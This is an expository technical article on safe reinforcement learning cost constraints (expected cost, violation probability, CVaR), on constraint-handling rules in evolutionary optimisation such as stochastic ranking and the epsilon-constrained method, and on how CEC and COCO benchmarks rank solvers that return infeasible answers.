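A policy's cost varies from episode to episode, so measuring how far the policy exceeds its limit requires first choosing which feature of the cost distribution the limit applies to. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list seven common formulations and write each as a function of the policy that must not exceed zero. Any amount above zero can then serve as the violation.

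With C for the cost of an episode and d for the limit, the main options are these:

- **Expected cost:** E[C] ≤ d. This is the constraint of the standard CMDP.
- **Probability of violation:** P(C > d) ≤ p, for some small p. A related version limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step at all.
- **The worst tail:** the average cost of the worst episodes, say the worst 10%, must not exceed d. The technical name for this average is conditional value at risk (CVaR).
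- **Every step:** the cost of each single step must stay under a limit, either on average or with certainty.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the tail version and defines it as

CVaR_α(C) = min over u of { u + E[max(0, C − u)] / (1 − α) },

where α = 0.9 corresponds to the worst 10% of episodes.

Two hypothetical robots run 1,000-step episodes in which each unsafe step has a cost of 1. The steady robot cuts through the same hazard zone at the start of every episode, spending 24 steps there in 90% of episodes and 30 in the rest. The erratic robot avoids the hazards completely in 98% of its episodes, but in the other 2% it gets stuck in a hazard zone at the first step and stays there for all 1,000.

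| Limit | Steady robot | Erratic robot | Higher under the feasibility-first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | 24.6 (meets it) | 20 (meets it) | The one with the higher return |
| Cost above 25 in at most 5% of episodes | 10% (breaks it) | 2% (meets it) | Erratic |
| Average of the worst 10% at most 25 | 30 (breaks it) | 200 (breaks it) | Steady |
| Expected cost at each step at most 0.025 | 1 at the worst step (breaks it) | 0.02 at every step (meets it) | Erratic |

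The erratic robot's worst 10% of episodes consists of the 2% that cost 1,000 and 8% that cost nothing, so the average is 200. If it got stuck in 3% of its episodes, its expected cost would be 30. The steady robot would then rank first on expected cost, but the erratic one would still rank first on the probability of violation.

The right ranking depends on the harm. If each unsafe step scratches the paint, expected cost is a sensible measure because it reflects the total number of scratches over many runs, and the erratic robot does less damage. If a robot burns out after 50 steps in a hazard zone, the steady robot never fails, while the erratic one burns out about once in 50 runs. A limit on probability can capture this difference if the threshold is set at 50. The chance of a cost above 50 is zero for the steady robot and 2% for the erratic one, which reverses the ranking in the second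 row of the table.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) criticises expected cost because averaging over many safe episodes can hide rare catastrophes, as it does for the erratic robot. Its method divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1, on the grounds that whether a policy exceeds the limit matters more than by how much. The steady robot's 30 and the erratic robot's 1,000 both become 1. The erratic robot then looks better, because it reaches 1 in only 2% of its episodes, compared with 10% for the steady robot. The method can therefore detect that violations are becoming more frequent, but its safety test can't distinguish a slight excess from a disaster. This is reasonable if every excess is equally catastrophic, but not if only very large costs are.

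Wachi and colleagues relate the formulations by showing that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, since every episode with an unsafe step adds at least 1 to the count. A limit of 0.05 on the expected number therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain an unsafe step. A limit of 25 gives no useful bound, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. A low probability doesn't guarantee a low expected number either. The erratic robot has an unsafe step in just 2% of its episodes but averages 20 per episode. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also treat the two kinds of limit as different problems. They extended their training method to limit probabilities directly, because people naturally state requirements such as "the drone must not collide" in that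 form.

A limit on the cost of a whole episode can be turned into a limit on each step if it must hold with certainty. Suppose an episode's cost must never exceed 25. Wachi and colleagues track how much of that budget remains, so a robot that has already incurred a cost of 24 may incur at most 1 on its next step. The table's limit on expected cost at each step does not provide this certainty. It accepts the erratic robot, because disasters are rare enough to keep the robot's average cost within the limit at every step.

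Many formulations discount future costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at t = 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start. Discounting helps the mathematics of learning, but few people would think a collision matters less because it happens later. The robot navigation paper above uses discounted cost only as a training aid and applies its limit to the undiscounted total. People must also decide whether a limit applies only to the final policy or also during training, a distinction that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes in its list of safety notions.

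The stricter formulations are also harder to check, because a test can easily miss rare events. Tomilin and colleagues test on 128 episodes. The erratic robot has about a 7.5% chance of never getting stuck in that many episodes, and its estimated cost would then be zero under every formulation. If it got stuck only once in 1,000 episodes, it would get through the test without getting stuck 88% of the time. Testing can't show that a limit holds with certainty, since no number of clean episodes can rule out a bad one. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a proof about the robot's dynamics or a separate safety program that blocks unsafe actions before the robot takes them.

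## Search methods that let infeasible solutions outrank feasible ones

Plan B runs 36 seconds over the agreed working hours, so a manager bound by the law can't use it. It can still be useful to a search program, because a small change might make it legal and leave it far cheaper than plan A. Several kinds of search sometimes rank a plan like B above a plan like A, although they usually return only a legal plan at the end.

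### Three ways strict ranking can mislead a search

The best feasible solution often lies exactly on the limit of one or more constraints, which are then called active, because the objective and the constraints tend to conflict. For example, if longer hours make production cheaper, the cheapest legal plan uses every permitted hour. Two of the 13 test problems in Runarsson and Yao's *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (2000) have six active constraints at the optimum.

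A search that stays feasible has little room to move near an optimum with active constraints. With one active constraint, about half of all small random steps from the optimum violate it. With six flat constraints meeting at right angles, only one step in 64 stays feasible. Much of what the search could learn therefore comes from nearby infeasible candidates, but the feasibility-first rule ranks them all below even a poor feasible candidate far away. Huang and colleagues call this an incorrect evaluation, which is a fair criticism when choosing parents but not necessarily when choosing the final answer.

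Strict ranking can also trap a search in one piece of a divided feasible set, as Coello Coello describes. Suppose a machine may run at 10 to 20 or 40 to 50 revolutions per minute, but vibrates too much in between, and its cheapest setting is 45. If every candidate is near 20, a search that uses strict ranking has to cross the whole gap in one step. Runarsson and Yao describe infeasible regions as possible "bridges" between the pieces.

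The third problem is early convergence, which Deb used niching to prevent. Wang, Wang and colleagues call the feasibility rule greedy for this reason in *Incorporating Objective Function Information into the Feasibility Rule for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*. They also count greediness as an advantage, because it moves the population towards the feasible set quickly.

### The coefficient at which two solutions trade places

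The oldest way to let an infeasible candidate win is to rank by f(x) + Rν(x) with a moderate penalty coefficient R. Suppose x has the better objective and y has the smaller violation. Their scores are equal when

f(x) + Rν(x) = f(y) + Rν(y),

and solving for R gives

R* = (f(y) − f(x)) / (ν(x) − ν(y)).

Runarsson and Yao call R* the critical penalty coefficient of the pair. For B and A it is (10 − 4) / (0.01 − 0) = 600, so B ranks higher if R is below 600 and A ranks higher if R is above it. Since the costs are in thousands of euros, A ranks above B only if the penalty for an extra hour is more than 600,000 euros. B ranks above D whatever the coefficient, because B has both a lower cost and a smaller violation.

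| R | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.01 | 5 | 9.5 | B, C, D, A |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 302 | 59 | B, A, D, C |
| 1,000 | 10 | 14 | 3,002 | 509 | A, B, D, C |

Runarsson and Yao call it under-penalisation when R is so small that violations do not affect the order. For these four plans, this happens when R is below about 0.67, and the order is then by cost: C, B, D, A. Over-penalisation occurs when R is so large that the objective no longer affects any comparison involving an infeasible candidate. Here it begins at R = 600, and the order is the same as under the feasibility-first rule. Runarsson and Yao therefore class methods that rank every infeasible candidate below every feasible one as over-penalisation.

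As R rises from zero, the order of the four plans changes four times between 0.67 and 2.8, and a fifth time at 600. Values of 3, 30 and 300 for R all give the same order, but raising R from 1 to 3 moves A from last place to second. This makes R awkward to tune by trial and error.

The critical coefficients also change during a run, because they depend on which candidates are in the population. They depend on how the program measures violation, too. Squaring the violations, as Runarsson and Yao do, would raise the critical coefficient for A and B from 600 to 60,000.

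Some methods start with a small penalty coefficient R and increase it over time. Runarsson and Yao expect this to work if the best solution without the constraints is close to the best feasible solution. If the two are far apart, the small early penalty leads the population away from the best feasible solution.

### Stochastic ranking

Runarsson and Yao's own method has no penalty coefficient. Instead, the user sets how often the objective alone decides a comparison. The ranking works like this:

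1. Put the candidates in a random order.
2. Go down the list, comparing each candidate with the one below it. If both are feasible, the better objective wins. Otherwise, compare them by objective with probability P, and by violation with probability 1 − P.
3. If the lower candidate wins, swap the two.
4. Go through the list again, until a full sweep changes nothing or the number of sweeps equals the number of candidates.

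This is bubble sort, one of the simplest sorting algorithms, with some comparisons decided by a random choice of criterion.

In this example, P = 0.45 and the four plans start in the random order D, A, C, B. The program compares D with A and draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.62. This is above 0.45, so it ranks the two by violation, and A moves up. Next it compares D with C and draws 0.30, so it ranks them by the objective, and C moves up. Finally it compares D with B, and B moves up because it beats D on both criteria. The order after one sweep is A, C, B, D, and the second sweep starts from there. Different random numbers could put B or C on top.

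In a direct comparison, B and C each beat A 45% of the time, although B runs only 36 seconds over and C runs three hours over. Their rates are the same because the method considers only which of two violations is smaller, not by how much. Users therefore don't have to put violations and objectives on a common scale, but the method can't treat a small violation more leniently than a large one when the other solution is feasible.

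P has to be below one half because the user wants a feasible answer. When one candidate has the better objective and the other has the smaller violation, the one with the smaller violation wins with probability 1 − P. At P = 0.5 neither criterion has an advantage, and above that the ranking favours the better objective. Repeated comparisons strengthen even a slight bias. With P = 0.45, a candidate with a 55% chance of winning each comparison wins more than half of 20 independent comparisons about 59% of the time, and more than half of 200 about 91% of the time. With unlimited sweeps, any P below one half would give the strict order, so Runarsson and Yao fix the number of sweeps and adjust only P.

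They tested the method on 13 functions, with 30 runs on each. The search was a standard evolution strategy, an evolutionary algorithm that relies mainly on random mutation. It produced 200 candidates per generation and kept the best 30 as parents, for up to 1,750 generations, or 350,000 evaluations. With P = 0.45, all 30 runs found the optimum on six of the functions. On another, the best run reached 5126.497, slightly below the true optimum of 5126.498, because the program accepted small deviations from the equality constraints.

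Setting P to zero turns the method into the feasibility-first rule, so the paper compares the two using the same search. The feasibility-first rule did worse on six of the 13 functions and about equally well on the other seven. One of the six has a feasible set made up of many separate spheres, which fits the idea that a search can use infeasible candidates to get from one feasible region to another. But Runarsson and Yao tried many values of P on these same functions, so part of the advantage of a nonzero P may come from choosing a value that suits those functions.

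The results were also sensitive to P. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.475 improved the results on most functions, but on one function only 6 of 30 runs found any feasible solution. Venkatraman and Yen (2005), in *A Generic Framework for Constrained Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms*, cite this failure as a significant drawback of stochastic ranking. They mention it straight after recommending P = 0.45, so readers could think it happened at that value.

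To check that their results weren't due to the evolution strategy alone, Runarsson and Yao also ran it with a penalty that grew over time. When the penalty grew quickly, this method beat stochastic ranking on only one function. The search algorithm still mattered a great deal. Changing only the mutation settings considerably improved the results on the function that had caused the failures.

Researchers have since applied stochastic ranking to more than numerical functions. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, adapts it to rank policies, because a weighted sum of reward and constraint violation would require adjusting the weights.

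### A tolerance that shrinks to zero

The ε-constrained method, proposed by Takahama and Sakai, temporarily treats a candidate as feasible if its violation is at most ε. It then applies the usual three comparisons. If two candidates have the same violation, the one with the better objective value ranks higher.

| ε | Plans treated as feasible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A, B, D, C |
| 0.01 | A, B | B, A, D, C |
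| 0.5 | A, B, D | B, D, A, C |
| 3 | All | C, B, D, A |

At ε = 0, the ε-constrained method is the feasibility-first rule. At ε = 0.01, B ranks first because the program now compares it with A on cost alone. No penalty coefficient R can produce the order at ε = 0.5, because R would have to be below 2 to rank D above A and above about 2.67 to rank A above C. The ε-constrained method can produce it because it ignores violations below the threshold and, above the threshold, compares violations before the objective.

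If ε stayed at 0.01, the population would tend to gather at the new edge, among plans that run 36 seconds over, so the program has to reduce ε during the run. This temporary threshold is separate from the equality tolerance δ.

*RDEx-CSOP* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a schedule. The algorithm sorts the population by violation and sets ε so that a chosen share counts as feasible. This share is 80% at the start of the run and 20% halfway through. Once the algorithm has used 80% of its evaluations, ε is zero, so the last fifth of the search follows the strict rule. Because ε is set from the population's own violations, it adjusts to their scale, and the user doesn't have to know in advance whether a violation of 0.01 is large or small.

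*Memetic Viability Evolution for Constrained Optimization* (Maesani, Iacca and Floreano, 2015) reports that an algorithm combining the method with differential evolution won the 2006 and 2010 contests at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation. Differential evolution makes new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third. The paper also notes that two algorithms using Deb's three comparisons achieved competitive results. Competition entries differ in much more than their ranking rule, so these wins are weak evidence of how much ε contributed.

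### Reserving room for infeasible candidates

A program can also deliberately keep some infeasible candidates in the population. For example, if it reserves 20 of 100 places for them, no feasible candidate can take those places, however good it is. The program can still use the strict rule to fill the other 80.

COMOGA, a genetic algorithm by Surry and Radcliffe, aims for a target share of feasible candidates. As Venkatraman and Yen describe it, the algorithm selects some candidates by objective and the others by constraint violation, and adjusts the proportions until it is close to the target. If too many candidates are feasible, it can select more by objective, which makes room for infeasible ones with good objective values.

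Wang and colleagues keep the strict rule but let some of the candidates it rejects re-enter the population. Each parent produces one new candidate, and the rule decides which of the two survives. If the new candidate loses but has the better objective, the program saves it in an archive. At the end of the generation, archived candidates can replace members of the population in a comparison based only on the objective. So if B were the offspring of A, it would lose to A, enter the archive and might then return to the population. Wang and colleagues report that their method did at least as well as leading alternatives on two competition test sets, and that its advantage grew with the number of variables. But the method also changes how the search creates new candidates, so these results don't isolate the effect of the archive.

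### Treating violation as a second objective

Another group of methods treats cost and violation as two objectives to minimise. One candidate ranks above another only if it dominates the other, meaning it is no worse on either objective and better on at least one. Among the four plans, A, B and C tie for first place because A has the lowest violation, C has the lowest cost, and B is between them on both. D comes last because B is better on both.

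This avoids choosing a coefficient, but it doesn't determine which of the tied plans the search should pursue. A plan that cost nothing and ran 500 hours over would also share first place, since no plan could be cheaper. Runarsson and Yao object that the two-objective version is no easier than the original problem, because the program still has to balance the objectives. Some later methods limit which candidates can tie. Wang and colleagues describe one that first removes every candidate whose violation is larger than the worst in the previous generation.

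Venkatraman and Yen address this by splitting the search into two phases. In the first, the program ignores the objective and ranks candidates only by violation until it finds a feasible one. In the second, it treats cost and violation as two objectives and always copies the best feasible candidate into the next generation, so it can explore infeasible regions without losing that candidate. If the population contained only B, C and D, the first phase would rank them B, D, C. Once A appeared, the second phase would rank A, B and C equally and carry A forward.

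The first phase ignores the objective, which a penalty method would still take into account. Venkatraman and Yen think that many algorithms fail to find feasible solutions because they use the objective too early. The strict rule also ignores the objective until a feasible candidate appears, so their method differs from it only after that point.

### Filter methods

Nonlinear programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with curved objectives and constraints, often uses methods that move a single point instead of a population. At each step, such a method uses the slopes of the functions to propose a new point, then accepts or rejects it. This choice is difficult when the new point lowers the objective but increases the violation. A penalty function can determine whether to accept the point, but someone has to choose R.

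Roger Fletcher and Sven Leyffer developed filter methods to avoid having to choose a penalty weight. The filter is a list of pairs, each giving the objective value and the constraint violation at an earlier point. The method accepts a new point unless some pair in the list is at least as good on both measures.

Suppose the list contains only D's pair, (9, 0.5). The method accepts a step to B, at (4, 0.01), and removes D's pair because B has both a lower cost and a smaller violation. It would then accept a step to A, which has a smaller violation than B, or to C, which has a lower cost, but not a step back to D. The search can therefore leave the feasible set and come back, as long as it doesn't return to a point that is no better on either measure than one it has already visited.

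Practical versions usually also require a minimum improvement, so that the search can't advance by ever smaller amounts. They may cap the violation to exclude points that have good objective values but are far from feasible. If the method can't find an acceptable step, it temporarily ignores the objective and just reduces the violation. A filter only determines whether to take a step, so it gives the user no reason to prefer C to A as an answer.

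### Which rule finds better solutions

A fair test changes only the ranking rule. Ghasemzadeh, Babakhani and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *GNBG-C*. They ran differential evolution with the strict rule, with an adaptive ε and with a penalty coefficient of 1,000,000 on eight sets of 15 artificial problems, each with ten variables. They ran each version 30 times on every problem, or 450 times per set. The figures below show how far the best feasible solution was from the known optimum, averaged over the runs that found a feasible solution.

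| Problem set | Feasible share of search space | Strict, after 2,500 evaluations | ε, after 2,500 | Strict, after 10,000 | ε, after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 23.8% | 89.3 | 89.2 | 49.1 | 47.3 |
| Medium | 4.4% | 89.5 | 91.3 | 47.7 | 46.4 |
| Tight | 0.6% | 106.6 | 108.9 | 66.6 | 57.2 |
| Five active constraints | 0.3% | 108.5 | 118.5 | 63.7 | 61.3 |
| Mostly nonlinear | 1.7% | 97.4 | 101.2 | 51.5 | 48.6 |
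| Constraints on most variables | 0.2% | 104.1 | 105.9 | 61.3 | 51.9 |
| Badly scaled | 1.9% | 107.1 | 109.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |
| Redundant constraints | 4.1% | 98.4 | 101.0 | 52.8 | 49.4 |

The strict rule was ahead in seven of the eight sets after 2,500 evaluations, but the ε version was ahead in all eight by the end. Several of the differences are small. In the loose set, for example, the final gap is under 2, while the standard deviation across runs is about 17. The differences of more than 9 in the tight set and in the set whose constraints involve most of the variables are harder to attribute to chance.

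The strict version also found feasible solutions faster on some sets of problems. On the problems with five active constraints, all 450 of its runs had found one after 2,500 evaluations, compared with 422 for the ε version. The strict version may therefore be better for a user who can run only a few simulations.

The penalty version finished within 1.6 of the strict rule in every set. This is expected from the analysis of critical coefficients, because a coefficient of 1,000,000 reverses the strict order only when the difference in objective is at least a million times the difference in violation.

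Stochastic ranking had the smallest final average in all eight sets by a wide margin. In the set with constraints on most variables, its final average was 17.5. However, it ran on an evolution strategy instead of differential evolution, so these results can't be credited to the ranking rule alone. After 2,500 evaluations, a genetic algorithm or a particle swarm (a search in which candidates move partly towards the best points found so far) led in every set, and both used the strict rule.

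The design of the problems probably helps the relaxed rules, because Ghasemzadeh and colleagues built each problem so that the best solution without constraints is also feasible. Following the objective through infeasible solutions therefore eventually leads to a feasible optimum. In many real problems, it leads away from the feasible set. For example, if nutritional requirements are ignored, the cheapest diet is no food. These results don't show whether the ε version would still do better on such problems.

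The strict rule did better in an earlier comparison on problems that change over time. Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems*, combined differential evolution with the strict rule, ε, stochastic ranking and a penalty. The objective changed every 1,000 evaluations, so the search had little time to recover. The strict rule had the lowest average error on all five test functions in one group, although its lead over ε was usually small. Results on another group were mixed, and no rule was best overall. Stochastic ranking needed the fewest evaluations when it did reach the optimum, and the penalty reached it most often.

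The error measure affects this result too. The usual measure takes the objective of the best candidate whether or not it is feasible, which favoured the relaxed rules. Ameca-Alducin and colleagues instead counted the worst candidate in the population whenever the best one was infeasible. Their version is reasonable if people need a usable solution at every moment, but it heavily penalises a search for temporarily ranking an infeasible candidate first, as the relaxed rules are meant to do.

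Tao and colleagues' ε algorithm had the highest total score in a comparison of four entries on the 2025 competition problems. Each algorithm ran 25 times on each of the 28 problems, all of which had 30 variables. The four did not differ significantly in final solution quality (p = 0.408), but they did in how quickly they reached a target. Tao and colleagues did not test the same algorithm with ε set to zero throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether the relaxed ranking made it faster.

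Some researchers now let a program choose the rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Component Auto-Configuration of Differential Evolution Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes seven options, including the strict rule, a fixed ε of 0.05 and stochastic ranking. Automating the choice makes sense because results so far are mixed. The strict rule looks best when evaluations are scarce or feasibility is urgent, while a relaxed rule is worth trying when there is time to explore and the optimum probably lies on a boundary.

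### The returned answer is usually feasible

In most of these methods, an infeasible candidate can outrank feasible ones during the search but cannot be the final result. Tao and colleagues' program returns the best feasible solution it has found, even if an infeasible one ranked first for most of the run. Venkatraman and Yen's program keeps its best feasible candidate once it has found one. Runarsson and Yao say they want only feasible final solutions, and calculate their results from feasible solutions alone. A manager using any of these programs could receive A, or a cheaper legal plan descended from B, but not B itself.

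A penalty method may rank an infeasible candidate first, so the program needs to record the best feasible candidate separately, unless the penalty coefficient reflects the actual loss from violating the constraint.

Any such record stays empty if the search finds no feasible solution, as in the 24 runs that failed at P = 0.475. A benchmark still has to score those runs.

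## How optimisation benchmarks score solvers that return infeasible answers

Most solvers make random choices, so their answers vary from run to run. Benchmarks therefore run each solver many times on every problem and compare the sets of answers. The competitions at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) use 25 runs. The feasibility-first rule can sort those 25 answers from best to worst, but it doesn't determine which of two solvers is better when each returns a mix of feasible and infeasible answers.

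### Medians, means and a misleading average

One way to summarise 25 runs is to sort them with the feasibility-first rule and take the 13th. This median is an actual run with its own objective value and violation, so the same rule can be used to compare it with another solver's median run. But the median doesn't show how bad the worst runs are, and a solver that fails in 12 of 25 runs can have the same median as one that never fails.

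The mean takes every run into account, but it is hard to interpret when some runs are infeasible. *A Modified Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy with Restarts for Constrained Real-World Problems* (Hellwig and Beyer, 2020) reports results for a power-systems problem on which the solver found a feasible answer in 19 of 25 runs. The worst run had an objective of −2.04, which would be better than the best run's 0.18 if the answer were feasible. The mean objective, 44.07, included the infeasible runs. A solver could lower such a mean by violating the constraints more often.

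### The three tiers of the 2010 competition

The 2010 competition avoided this problem by using the mean objective only for solvers that were feasible in every run. Suganthan (2010), in *Comparison of Results on the 2010 CEC Benchmark Function Set*, gives the ranking rule for each problem:

1. Solvers with a feasibility rate of 100% come first, ordered by mean objective.
2. Solvers with a rate between 0% and 100% come next, ordered by that rate.
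3. Solvers with a rate of 0% come last, ordered by constraint violation.

The feasibility rate is the share of runs that find at least one feasible solution, as Mallipeddi and Suganthan (2010), in *Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2010 Competition*, define it. Here is how the rule would rank four hypothetical solvers on a minimisation problem:

| Solver | Feasible runs | Mean objective | Mean violation | Rank |
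|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 25 of 25 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Sharp | 24 of 25 | 10 | 0.001 | 2 |
| Lucky | 1 of 25 | 5,000 | 40 | 3 |
| Close | 0 of 25 | 9 | 0.0002 | 4 |

The reliable solver ranks above the sharp one because of a single run, even though the reliable solver's answers are ten times worse. It would still rank higher if its mean objective were a million. The lucky solver ranks above the close one for a similar reason, even though the lucky solver usually violates the constraints by a huge margin.

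Whether the sharp solver deserves second place depends on how much harm a failed run does. Suppose its 24 feasible runs average 10 and a failure does as much harm as an objective of K. Its expected result is then 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × K, which equals the reliable solver's 100 when K is 2,260. Someone who needs an answer at a fixed time and can't try again might well set K higher than that. A designer who can run the program again overnight would not, because if the sharp solver fails in 4% of runs, two independent runs both fail only 0.16% of the time.

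A difference of one run is also weak evidence about reliability. If both solvers fail in 4% of runs, each has a 36% chance of completing 25 runs without a failure. There is then a 23% chance that the solver with the worse objective has no failures and the other has at least one, which would rank the first solver higher by luck alone.

Twelve algorithms entered the 2010 competition. The organisers used 18 problems, each in a 10-variable and a 30-variable version, and added up each algorithm's ranks over the 36 versions. Takahama and Sakai's ε-constrained algorithm won with an average rank of 2.75, and the runner-up averaged 4.11.

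### What changed between 2006 and 2025

The 2006 competition measured reliability in a gentler way. Liang, Runarsson and colleagues (2006), in *Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2006 Special Session*, published the best-known solution to each of the 24 problems. A run succeeded if it found a feasible solution whose objective was within 0.0001 of that value. They then combined speed and reliability in one number:

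success performance = mean evaluations in successful runs × total runs / successful runs.

A solver that succeeds in 24 of 25 runs, and needs an average of 48,000 evaluations when it does, scores 50,000. One failure makes it look about 4% slower, whereas the 2010 rule would rank it below every solver that never failed. The formula counts a failed run as taking as many evaluations as the average successful one, however long it actually took. It also gives no score to a solver that never gets within 0.0001 of the optimum, so the reliable solver above would probably not get one.

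Liang and colleagues told entrants to sort their own runs with the feasibility-first rule, but didn't say how the organisers would rank the solvers. Hellwig and Beyer, who reviewed these benchmarks in 2018, couldn't work out the ranking from the published results either. One of the 24 problems had no known feasible solution, and its "best-known" solution was slightly infeasible.

The 2010 and 2017 competitions stopped publishing the optimal values, which made success rates impossible to compute and left the feasibility rate as the main measure of reliability. For 2017, the organisers replaced the three tiers with two rankings, as Hellwig and Beyer describe:

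- The ranking by means puts the higher feasibility rate first. It settles ties by mean violation and any remaining ties by mean objective.
- The ranking by medians applies the feasibility-first rule to each solver's median run.

The organisers add the two ranks and then sum over all problems. If the median runs of the four hypothetical solvers resemble their means, the result is this:

| Solver | Rank by means | Rank by medians | Total |
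|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sharp | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Lucky | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Close | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The sharp solver now ties with the reliable one, because its one failure doesn't affect its median. The close solver catches up with the lucky one, because a median run that misses by 0.0002 beats one that misses by 40. Both changes seem like improvements, though a tie does little to help someone choose a solver.

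The 2020 competition used 57 problems from real applications, such as chemical plants, machine parts and livestock feed. Hellwig and Beyer's entry found a feasible solution in all 25 runs on 44 problems, in some runs on six and in no runs on seven.

One of the six shows how tiny violations can lower a feasibility rate. On a chemical-process problem, only 7 of the 25 runs counted as feasible, although the mean violation was below 10⁻²⁷ in every run. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't distinguish 1 from 1 + 10⁻²⁷. The competition tolerated small deviations only on equality constraints, so any excess on an inequality made a run infeasible. A small tolerance for inequalities would have made all 25 runs feasible. Under the 2010 rule, this solver would rank below every solver whose runs on that problem were all feasible.

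The newest constrained problems come from the 2025 competition, and Tao and colleagues used them to compare four entries. For 2026, Zhengzhou University's Computational Intelligence Laboratory has called for results on problems with bound constraints, which only keep each variable within a range. Infeasible answers are hardly an issue there, since a solver can always move an out-of-range value back within its bounds.

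### Hellwig and Beyer's objections

Hellwig and Beyer's review supports ordering answers by the feasibility-first rule, and says that a benchmark using another order should give convincing reasons for it. Most of their criticism concerns how benchmarks use the ordered answers to rank solvers.

Hellwig and Beyer prefer the 2017 method to the 2010 one because it considers both means and medians, but they object to simply adding the two ranks. If three solvers finish first, second and third by means and third, second and first by medians, all three tie. According to their review, such ties occur regularly when researchers compare similar variants of one algorithm. They suggest adding a third ranking based on speed, for instance one that uses the results after 10% and 50% of the evaluations.

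Another weakness of rank sums is that the order of two solvers can depend on which other solvers are entered. In the 2010 results, jDEsoco came third with a rank sum of 177, just ahead of DCDE with 179. If CDEb6e6rl, which came eighth, had not entered, every solver would have moved up one place on each problem where CDEb6e6rl had beaten it. CDEb6e6rl beat jDEsoco on 10 of the 36 problem versions and DCDE on 13, so their sums would have been 167 and 166. DCDE would have taken third place, although neither solver's own results had changed. Hellwig and Beyer note that few simple ways of combining rankings avoid this, so it is a reason to distrust narrow gaps rather than to reject the method.

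The review also advises against adding ranks across problem sizes, because users know how many variables their problem has and can choose a solver accordingly. In 2010, jDEsoco came sixth on the problems with 10 variables and third on those with 30, where it was one rank point behind second place. Its overall rank of third does not show that it did better on the larger problems.

Hellwig and Beyer also warn against overinterpreting tiny differences. If two solvers reliably approach an optimum of zero and average 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹¹, ranking one above the other is questionable. The gap has no practical meaning, but it moves the worse solver down a full rank, just as a gap of a million between neighbouring solvers would.

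The choice of problems affects how often feasibility decides a rank. By the review's estimate, the feasible set covers more than 0.1% of the search space in only 12 of the 112 problem versions from 2017. On problems like these, many solvers will find no feasible answer in some runs, and the objective then has little or no effect on their rank. A high total rank may therefore reflect how well a solver finds the feasible set more than how well it optimises within it.

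### Counting evaluations instead of ranking answers

COCO (Comparing Continuous Optimizers) is a software platform that measures how many evaluations a solver needs to reach a series of targets. Hellwig and Beyer reviewed its suite of constrained problems in 2018, shortly before the suite was released. Each problem had 51 targets, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 above the optimal objective value to 10⁻⁸ above it. A solver reached a target only when it found a feasible solution at least that good, so the suite didn't need a rule for ordering infeasible solutions.

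This method reverses the 2010 ranking of the reliable and sharp solvers. Suppose the optimum is 9 and each feasible run ends at the solver's mean. The reliable solver ends 91 above the optimum and reaches only the easiest target. The sharp solver ends 1 above the optimum and reaches 11 targets in each of 24 runs.

The sharp solver's failed run still raises its average runtime, which is the total number of evaluations across all runs divided by the number of successful runs. Evaluations are counted until a run reaches the target or, if it fails, until it ends. If 24 runs reach a target after 4,000 evaluations each and the failed run stops after 10,000, the average runtime is (24 × 4,000 + 10,000) / 24, or about 4,417. The failure adds roughly 10%, which is a fair estimate of the extra evaluations needed by someone who can restart the solver.

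COCO could work without ranking infeasible answers partly because of how its designers built the problems. Every problem came with a feasible starting point, so every solver had at least one feasible solution to return. All the constraints were inequalities, and each feasible set was connected. The suite therefore provided little evidence of how solvers cope when the main difficulty is finding any feasible solution.

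Hellwig and Beyer's main concern is that a solver gets no credit for approaching the feasible set from outside. A solver that starts from a random population instead of the supplied point may spend most of its evaluations reaching the feasible set, then hit many targets in quick succession. Such solvers are hard to tell apart because their progress curves stay flat for a long time and rise sharply near the end.

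They consider two remedies. One is to add the violation to the objective and compare the sum with COCO's targets, but a good objective could then cancel out a violation. In the production example, if A's cost of 10 were the lowest legal cost, the illegal plan B would score 4 + 0.01 = 4.01 and meet every target. The other is to give the violation its own targets and a second plot. This seems better because solvers would get credit for progress towards feasibility without anyone having to decide how much objective a unit of violation is worth.

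### When each evaluation is expensive

The CEC competitions of 2010 and 2017 allowed 20,000 evaluations per variable. If one evaluation is a crash simulation that takes a day, a designer may have time for only a hundred in total. Bayesian optimisation methods are meant for such cases. After each evaluation, the program updates a statistical model that predicts the objective at untested points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, then uses the model to choose the next point. Constrained versions also model each constraint, so they can estimate the probability that an untested point is feasible.

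Optimisers often choose the next point by its expected improvement, the average amount by which the model predicts it will beat the best feasible result so far. Constrained methods often multiply this by the probability that the point is feasible. A point with an expected improvement of 5 and a 30% chance of being feasible scores 1.5, so it ranks above a point with an expected improvement of 1 and a 90% chance, which scores 0.9.

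This calculation can't be used until the program has found a feasible point, because there is no result to improve on. Michael Gelbart, Jasper Snoek and Ryan Adams proposed ignoring the objective until then and testing the point most likely to be feasible, which in the example is the 90% point. This method compares probabilities of feasibility rather than known violations, which the feasibility-first rule would compare here.

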